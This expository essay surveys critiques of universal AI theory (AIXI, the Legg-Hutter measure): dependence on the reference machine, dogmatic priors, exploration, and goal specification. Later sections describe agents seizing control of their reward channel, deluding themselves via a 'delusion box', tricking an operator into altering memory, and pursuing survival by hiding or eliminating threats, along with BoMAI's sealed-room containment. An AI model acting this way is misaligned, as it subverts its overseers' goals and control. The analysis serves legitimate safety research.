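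Under the indifference prior, every policy has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Suppose the agent lives for m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. On the machine that defines this prior, every program begins with a key of m extra bits. At each step, the machine flips the agent's action if the key's bit for that step is 1, then passes it to the environment. All keys have the same weight, so the environment receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. If the environment rewards action 1, an agent that always chooses 1 receives the reward at any given step under half of the keys, and so does an agent that always chooses 0. The agent can't improve by learning, because the reward reveals the key's bit for that step but not for the next.

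Leike and Hutter themselves call this machine unnatural. If the agent lives a million steps, the machine can't have any program shorter than a million bits. The result also fails if the machine stays the same but the agent lives longer.

The dogmatic prior doesn't need such long programs. For example, suppose a robot pulls one of two levers at every step. The left lever gives a reward of 0.2, and the right lever, which the robot has never pulled, would give 1. The robot's prior contains an environment that behaves exactly like an ordinary universal mixture as long as the robot pulls the left lever. After the first pull of the right lever, this environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

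They give the threatening environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. If ε = 0.1 and the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the threatening environment has a weight of 0.91 and the ordinary mixture 0.09.

| | If the threat is real (0.91) | Under the ordinary mixture (0.09) | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling left | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
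| Try the right lever | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.09 |

The robot therefore pulls left. After 1,000 steps it has earned 200, when it could have earned 1,000. Experience doesn't correct the mistake. One pull of the right lever would refute the threat, but the robot never pulls it, and while it keeps pulling left, the threatening environment predicts every percept exactly as well as the ordinary mixture. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their weights at 0.91 and 0.09 forever.

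A predictor recovers from a bias of 300 bits because each observation tests all its hypotheses, whereas the robot's observations test only what happens when it pulls left.

Leike and Hutter prove that a prior of this kind exists for every computable policy. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the ordinary mixture predicts that doing so will give an average reward above ε. If the left lever gave a reward of only 0.05, the robot might risk the right one. If the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI averages 1/3 per step, while an agent that guessed at random would average 1/2.

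This problem affects Bayesian agents in general, not just AIXI, if the designer may choose any weights for the environments. Leike and Hutter name one notable exception, ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing effective horizon, to which Hutter's self-optimizing theorem applies.

Meulemans and colleagues find that the problem may be worse for embedded agents, which include themselves in their hypotheses. The robot with the levers has a false belief about the world outside it. An embedded agent may also believe that agents which deviate from a certain policy tend to live in universes with low rewards, so its own deviation would be evidence that it lives in such a universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every deterministic policy and every deterministic environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response.

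### What remains of AIXI's optimality

The Legg-Hutter score depends on the machine in the same way, because it weights environments by the universal prior. AIXI is certain to have the highest score only when it uses the same machine as the score.

Leike and Hutter prove this with an environment in which the first action determines all the rewards. Suppose an AIXI based on one machine begins with action a. In this environment, beginning with a gives a reward of 0 forever, and beginning with any other action gives a reward of 1 forever. A second machine can give this environment a weight of 0.999. Measured with the second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999. Hibbard had described a similar case in 2008, with an environment that gives AIXI no reward for its first n steps and gives another agent the full reward.

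Conversely, for any computable policy, even one that never does anything, there is a machine on which the policy's score is arbitrarily close to the maximum. Balanced Pareto optimality, which Hutter had proved for AIXI, amounts to having the maximum score, so it also depends on the choice of machine.

Ordinary Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. Suppose another policy did at least as well as policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would have to choose different actions after some history. One can then construct an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action, and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than the other policy in this environment, which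 contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that does nothing. Using a much smaller class of environments wouldn't change this, since the environment in the proof has only finitely many states. Hutter's other guarantee, the self-optimizing theorem, doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or subjective. They call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence, although they think it may still serve as a gold standard.

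### The search for a natural machine

These results would matter less if the theory could exclude perverse machines. Müller tried to do this by measuring how easily machines can imitate one another. U_bad can imitate U_nice with one extra bit, but U_nice needs a million bits to imitate U_bad, because it has to receive the whole string s. Müller imagines a random walk that feeds coin tosses to a machine and moves to whichever machine the tosses make it imitate. Natural machines would be those the walk visits often.

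Suppose U_nice and U_bad were the only machines. The walk would leave U_bad with probability 1/2 and return to it with probability about 2^-1,000,000. In the long run, it would spend about 2^-999,999 of its time there. The average probability of s over both machines would also be about 2^-999,999, which is close to U_nice's value and far from 1/2.

The method fails for the set of all universal machines. Müller constructs an endless series of machines, each of which mostly imitates the next. The walk moves from the first to the second with probability at least 1/2, then onward with probabilities of at least 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The product of these bounds is about 0.29, so the walk has at least about that chance of never coming back. Long-run shares of time therefore don't exist. They do exist for some restricted sets of machines, but somebody has to choose the set.

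Müller also gives a general reason to expect failure. Suppose a physicist describes the state of a gas as a string of bits. She may list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round, and a computable rule translates one code into the other. If a set of machines has long-run shares, so does the set that prints the same outputs in the other code, and each translated string gets the probability of the original. Since neither code is the natural one, Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, but his argument is hard to avoid, because rejecting a translation as too complicated requires a measure of complexity, which again requires a machine.

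A common reply is that natural machines are short. One could accept a machine only if it and a chosen standard machine can each imitate the other with few extra bits. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that a dogmatic machine can pass both tests. With ε = 0.01, it needs only about seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the standard machine needs a description of itself, of ε and of the policy that the prior enforces, and a policy such as "always pull left" is very short. A person who read the description would notice the threat and reject the machine, but this judgement would come from outside the theory.

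Hibbard proposes defining environments in an ordinary programming language, with numerical variables and with lower and upper limits on program length. The lower limit excludes tricks such as a one-bit program for a favourite environment. Numerical variables make it likely that similar actions have similar results, as they usually do in the physical world. This is a reasonable way to get a useful measure, but it answers the second premise by using knowledge of our world that the theory doesn't provide. Researchers who train neural networks on the output of random programs face the same choice when they select a language and the probabilities of its instructions.

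The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests updating the universal prior on data from our universe before using it to measure intelligence. One commenter replies that the agent is supposed to do this by itself. The update would remove much of the machine's influence on predictions but not the threat to the robot, because no record of people's lives rules out a punishment that applies only to this robot.

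An essay in Glass Bead makes a more philosophical objection, that Solomonoff's justification of simplicity is circular. It argues that preferring short programs amounts to assuming that the data are computable, and that the proof of reliability holds only under that assumption. This is correct, but a reader who accepts that some program produces the data still has to choose a machine, and the objection doesn't address that choice.

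### Exploration as a remedy

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts later rewards has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little beyond its prior, so it may never make the observations that would correct the prior. BayesExp avoids this by exploring more, so its average shortfall against the best policy tends to zero whichever machine defines its prior.

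The robot example shows the drawback of this guarantee. With 1,000 steps left, the right lever earns 1,000 if the threat is false and 0 if it is real, while the left lever earns 200 in either case. The right lever is better only if the probability that the threat is real is below 0.8. The robot's prior puts it at 0.91, so the robot expects to lose by exploring. An exploration rule makes it pull the right lever anyway. In the story this gains 800, but if the threat were real, the robot would lose the 200 it could have earned from the left lever.

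The robot would meet the guarantee even after that disaster. Once it is in hell, every policy earns 0, so its shortfall against the best policy is also 0. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that the guarantee is a good standard of optimality. They add that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Meulemans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. The robot would draw the ordinary mixture about once in 11 draws and might then try the right lever. Such methods can make an agent approach optimal behaviour in every environment of its class, but their randomness can leave it unable to act. Meulemans and colleagues describe safe exploration that overcomes dogmatic beliefs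 as an open problem.

Exploration therefore restores a guarantee about learning that holds for every machine, but not the claim that a universal prior is enough for an agent to judge which risks are worth taking.

### Critics who want a narrower target

Some critics conclude that a theory of intelligence should specify the environments it covers. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) quotes Ben Goertzel's definition, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) says that AIXI's all-encompassing design somewhat loses Goertzel's emphasis on the real world, although the two approaches agree at a basic level.

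*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) gives Goertzel's two formal measures of intelligence. Pragmatic general intelligence is an agent's expected performance over goals and environments drawn from two specified probability distributions. Efficient pragmatic general intelligence also adjusts for the computing effort each goal takes.

Suppose 90 per cent of an agent's tasks are housework and 10 per cent are chess, and efficiency is performance divided by effort.

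| Agent | Housework | Chess | Effort per task | Pragmatic | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.082 |
| Large general system | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

The general system is more intelligent by the first measure and the household robot by the second. AIXI would do very badly on the second because it uses unlimited computing. But an agent that does almost nothing can also look efficient. If its performance and effort were both 0.01, its efficiency would be 1, far above both agents in the table.

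Goertzel's definitions make the choice of environments explicit, which is better than hiding it in a reference machine, but they don't remove the choice. Anyone free to choose the two distributions can make almost any agent look intelligent, much as Leike and Hutter do by choosing a reference machine.

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. In his view, an intelligent system must cope with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it only has to cope with insufficient knowledge.

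The reply that constants become negligible with enough data doesn't help every agent. If it takes 300 observations to offset the bias of a machine, an agent that has to decide after 20 can't rely on the theorem. Hibbard finds Wang's argument for limited resources convincing. He argues for finite models, citing an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits and has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations. However, a definition that requires limited resources doesn't determine what a limited agent should expect before it has data.

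*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* also calls the Legg-Hutter measure highly subjective, because the measure treats intelligence as a property of software, which needs an interpreter to act on the world. The paper instead considers body, environment and goals together. A physical body determines how the software runs, but anyone making a comparison must still choose which bodies and environments to include.

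François Chollet rejects universal intelligence as a goal. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that intelligence always has a scope, and that even human intelligence is highly specialized. People can very quickly find a nearly shortest route through a small number of towns, but when looking for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining town. They solve puzzles well in two dimensions and with difficulty in three, and are practically unable to solve them in four.

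Chollet compares this to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but would die almost anywhere beyond Earth. He accepts that the no-free-lunch theorem concerns a uniform distribution over all problems, which doesn't describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He concludes from it that learning requires assumptions. People learn quickly because they are born with useful ones, for instance about objects, numbers, space and the goals of others.

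Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, within a stated scope of tasks and adjusting for their difficulty. If two programs with the same prior knowledge reach the same level at a new puzzle, one after ten examples and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent. For now, he wants the scope to be the tasks that matter to humans, and he explicitly disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence.

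Chollet clearly specifies which environments count, and he admits that the value of one scope over another is subjective. His formal definition still depends partly on the reference machine, because it uses algorithmic information theory to measure difficulty and prior knowledge, and those measures vary with the programming language. This dependence is less harmful than in AIXI, because the list of tasks no longer comes from the machine. A perverse language could distort a task's measured difficulty, but it couldn't add an environment that punishes every agent for pulling the right lever.

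## The charge that universal models do not say which outcomes are better

The reference machine influences which environments an agent expects, but it doesn't determine what the agent should try to achieve. Critics say that a universal model supplies no goal, so people have to provide one. They make a separate claim that AIXI's goal concerns only its inputs, which makes it hard even to write down a goal about the outside world.

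### A goal from outside

AIXI receives its goal as a reward signal, and the Gödel machine accepts any utility function that its designer can write formally. Someone could reward the same AIXI agent for each patient who recovers or for each patient who dies. The universal prior hardly favors either arrangement, because for any program in which recovery earns the reward, a program that swaps the two rewards is only a few bits longer.

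AIXI still favours some outcomes over others, though they may be ones that nobody wanted. Its formula ranks futures by the reward it receives, so it prefers any future in which that reward stays high. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, agree that AIXI would eventually seek power over the world to secure its own reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, add that this arguably holds whatever rewards its creators choose.

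*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can write a complete utility function, because no physical computer could list and evaluate all the possibilities. This is too strong as stated, because a short formula can assign a number to endlessly many cases without listing them, just as the rules of chess score any finished game. The harder problem is finding a formula that matches what people want in cases they haven't considered.

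### Goals about inputs and goals about the world

Yudkowsky argues for the second claim by noting that AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs. One may represent the world as atoms, another as quantum fields and a third in a way that no person would recognize. They have in common only that they predict the next percept. Designers can replace the reward with any other function of the agent's inputs, but, as Yudkowsky puts it, "We can't get it to optimize a quality of the external universe."

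He illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, in which a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. Suppose designers want an agent with unlimited computing power to make as many gliders as possible. If they reward it whenever its sensor reports a glider, it can do just as well by sending the sensor a false signal. To make it pursue the gliders themselves, they need a rule that finds gliders in each program the agent considers as a hypothesis. One program may store the grid cell by cell, so that a glider is a pattern of five live cells. Another may store a list of moving objects with their positions and speeds. A third may predict the sensor's readings by a shortcut that doesn't represent gliders. A rule that counts patterns of cells works only for the first program.

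Yudkowsky described the problem as unsolved even though this world's laws are simple, the goal is simple and computing power is unlimited. He wanted an agent that could use any representation in its hypotheses and still behave as if its goal were to make gliders.

An opponent replied that Google Maps also works from limited inputs, yet it makes useful predictions about real roads and presents them in a form people understand. Yudkowsky answered that he was describing a limitation of AIXI, not of all software. His answer seems right, because engineers choose a map program's vocabulary of roads and junctions in advance, while a universal model has no such vocabulary.

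Even if an agent starts with a suitable vocabulary for its goal, the goal may no longer be well defined once the agent replaces its model of the world with a better one. De Blanc (2011) considers this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent might have the goal of collecting caloric, a fluid that chemists once thought was heat. Once the agent learns that heat is the motion of particles, its goal refers to nothing. De Blanc argues that such an agent needs a definite procedure for translating its goal before it can plan again.

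### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau examine what agents do when they can change their own inputs. A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent do this. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the environment and a program d for the box. When the environment sends the observation o, the agent receives d(o). At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged.

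Suppose an agent that seeks reward believes with probability P that it has such a box, and expects an average reward of r per step if it doesn't use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because a working box can set every reward to 1. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), because no environment gives more than 1. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

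P > 1 / (2 − r).

The threshold is about 0.71 if the reward for honest work is 0.6 per step and about 0.91 if it is 0.9, so a higher reward for honest work only makes the agent wait until it is more certain. Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward input | Sets the reward to 1 and can leave its other inputs unchanged |
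| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Replaces its inputs with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many possible environments | Avoids using it consistently |

The goal-seeking agent needs very little evidence of a box, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If a single observation shows that it has reached the goal, and honest work takes ten steps, it prefers the box once P exceeds 2^-9, or about 0.2 per cent.

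The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it can't learn anything about the environment from an observation it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that this agent may be the most suitable design for general AI. But its goal is to learn, so it is of little help to a designer who wants it to cure patients.

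Ring and Orseau call their results arguments rather than full proofs, and they assume the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. They also note that the Gödel machine's design would not stop an agent from using the box. Its protection against harmful rewrites doesn't help, because the box changes only the inputs used to calculate the machine's utility.

In a second version, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box receives the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a special case with only one alternative program, this agent's best policy is the same as for an agent whose only goal is to survive. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, which could mean hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

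### Utility computed from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges their well-being by what he believes about them, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about their condition.

The agent first learns a model q, the single program that best explains its history h. It then calculates

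u(h) = the sum of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z) over all z,

where z is a possible series of internal states of the model, P(z | h, q) is its probability given the history, and u_q is the utility of those states.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable in the environment keeps its value, true or false, for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the variable's next value, and it can overwrite its own observations. If it leaves them unaltered, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses correctly half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it always overwrites them, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it doesn't delude itself. If its goal were instead to predict the observation, it could get 1 at every step by overwriting each observation with its prediction.

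In his other example, the target is a variable that the agent never observes. The designers describe it only as the environment variable missing from the observations, and exactly one variable in the learned model fits that description. This is a small version of what Yudkowsky asked for, because the designers specify a goal about something in the world before the agent has learned its model.

Hibbard admits the method doesn't work for arbitrary environments. Designers who know nothing about the environment can't describe anything in it, and a description may match nothing in the learned model. He assumes suitable matching algorithms exist, so the glider problem remains unsolved unless the designers can foresee how the model will represent gliders. He also relies on two examples rather than a general proof. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations,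 so it loses its reason to keep them accurate.

Whether the agent achieves its goal also depends on the accuracy of its model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

Cohen and colleagues keep the reward signal but try to remove any benefit from seizing power to control it. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads its messages, types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximizes only the reward of the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and its remaining steps earn 0. Any effect on the outside world therefore comes too late to raise that episode's reward.

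This works only if BoMAI believes it. The agent may suppose that its reward is whatever the computer's memory contains, rather than what the operator enters. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit its experience. If the agent believes the first, it could see a benefit in tricking the operator into having someone alter the memory later.

Cohen and colleagues therefore give each world-model a weight proportional to β^s, where s is the number of memory cells it may use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model has unlimited memory between episodes, so it can update its picture of the outside world then without a penalty. A model that also tracks outside events during an episode should need more cells. If it needs 100 more and β is 1/2, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^100. This prior is related to the speed prior, but it penalizes memory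 instead of time.

BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose all the actions in some episodes, more often when it expects to learn more. Unlike BayesExp, it doesn't have to choose actions that it considers dangerous, although its safety then depends on the mentor's judgement. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's share of episodes tends to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They also prove that BoMAI eventually uses only models that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

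The last result assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks. This is weak evidence because it compares different tasks rather than two models of the same room. The theorem also does not rule out dangerous behaviour at first, and Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door ends its reward before it knew enough to make elaborate plans outside.

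BoMAI is far too slow to run. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues say they still know of no other algorithm with a comparable proof. BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not the answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this safe enough to correct by trial and error, but it means the operator still has to recognize a good outcome.

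### AIXI with other utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's total reward with a utility function u, which gives a non-negative number to every history of actions and percepts. The agent follows the policy π that maximizes

V(π) = the expected value of u(history),

where the universal mixture and π together determine the probability of each history. The environment then only has to send observations, and the user can specify the goal separately.

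Not every utility function has a best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can earn utility from a button only once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Step 10 earns 0.9 and step 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function u to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have utilities as close as one likes. The button violates this condition because waiting forever has a utility of 0, while histories that agree with it for a million steps can have a utility of nearly 1. They show that a best policy exists for every continuous u.

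They also have to decide what to do with hypotheses that may stop making predictions. Suppose a hypothesis gives one percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other percept 0.3. The missing 0.2 can represent a chance that the history ends, which researchers often interpret as the agent's death. The user then has to assign utilities to finite histories as well. Alternatively, the missing 0.2 can represent ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the expected utility in this case with a Choquet integral, which assumes the worst possible continuation.

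The choice can change what the agent does. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time it has a 1/2 probability of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^-t.

| Policy | If the missing probability means death | If it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

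If the end means death, the agent receives no more reward and action 1 is better. Under the other interpretation, the agent receives 1 per step even in the worst possible continuation, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment, so action 2 is better. The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is 0. If all rewards are negative, an agent that counts death as 0 may prefer to die, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on such suicidal behaviour.

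Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, and they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. One advantage of the pessimistic calculation is that a program can approximate its values from below if it can do the same for u. They note that this property can help to prove that AIXItl converges to AIXI, depending on the strength of the proof system.

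Their utility function still applies to histories, not to the world. Such a function can express a goal about the world, as Hibbard's does by using a history to estimate what is happening outside. But a user who wants gliders has to find a function that recognizes them from the agent's actions and observations, and the definition doesn't include a method for finding one.

### Competence without values

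Defenders of universal models can reply that a theory of competence need not be a theory of values. Genewein and colleagues, for example, define superintelligence by its abilities, without specifying what goals it should have. This is a good answer to the first claim, because a model with a built-in goal would be less general, and there is no reason to expect mathematics alone to show whether the hospital's goal is better than the poisoner's. But defenders who give this answer must accept that a proof of optimality is no evidence of a good outcome, since the proof applies equally to both goals.

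The reply is weaker against the second claim, because people can use a competent agent only if they can give it the goal they have in mind. According to Cohen and colleagues, doing this with rewards requires a reward signal that reflects the designers' satisfaction, an algorithm that maximizes that signal, and a guarantee that the agent earns more by doing the task than by doing anything else. AIXI is an ideal version of the algorithm, but the guarantee fails once the agent can take control of its reward.

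In an environment with a delusion box, an agent that gives itself the maximum reward gets the maximum score for that environment on the Legg-Hutter measure, even if it ignores the task. Defenders therefore have to concede that AIXI is a theory of competence at obtaining reward, which may differ from competence at doing what people want. Hibbard's method comes closest to making the two match, but only where the designers already know enough about the world to describe what they want.
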